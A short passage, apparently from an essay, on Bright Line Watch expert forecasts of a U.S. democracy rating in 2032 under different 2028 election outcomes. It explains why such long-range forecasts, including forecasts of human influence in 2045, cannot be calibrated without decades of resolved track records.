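The experts also expected a rating of 49 in 2032 if a Republican endorsed by Donald Trump wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if another Republican wins, and 72 if a Democrat wins. These forecasts may be too pessimistic as well, but Bright Line Watch can't correct them in the same way, because its correction comes from events that have already resolved. A similar correction to a forecast of human influence in 2045 would need a record of 20-year forecasts on comparable questions, and anyone starting now couldn't have one until the late 2040s at the earliest.
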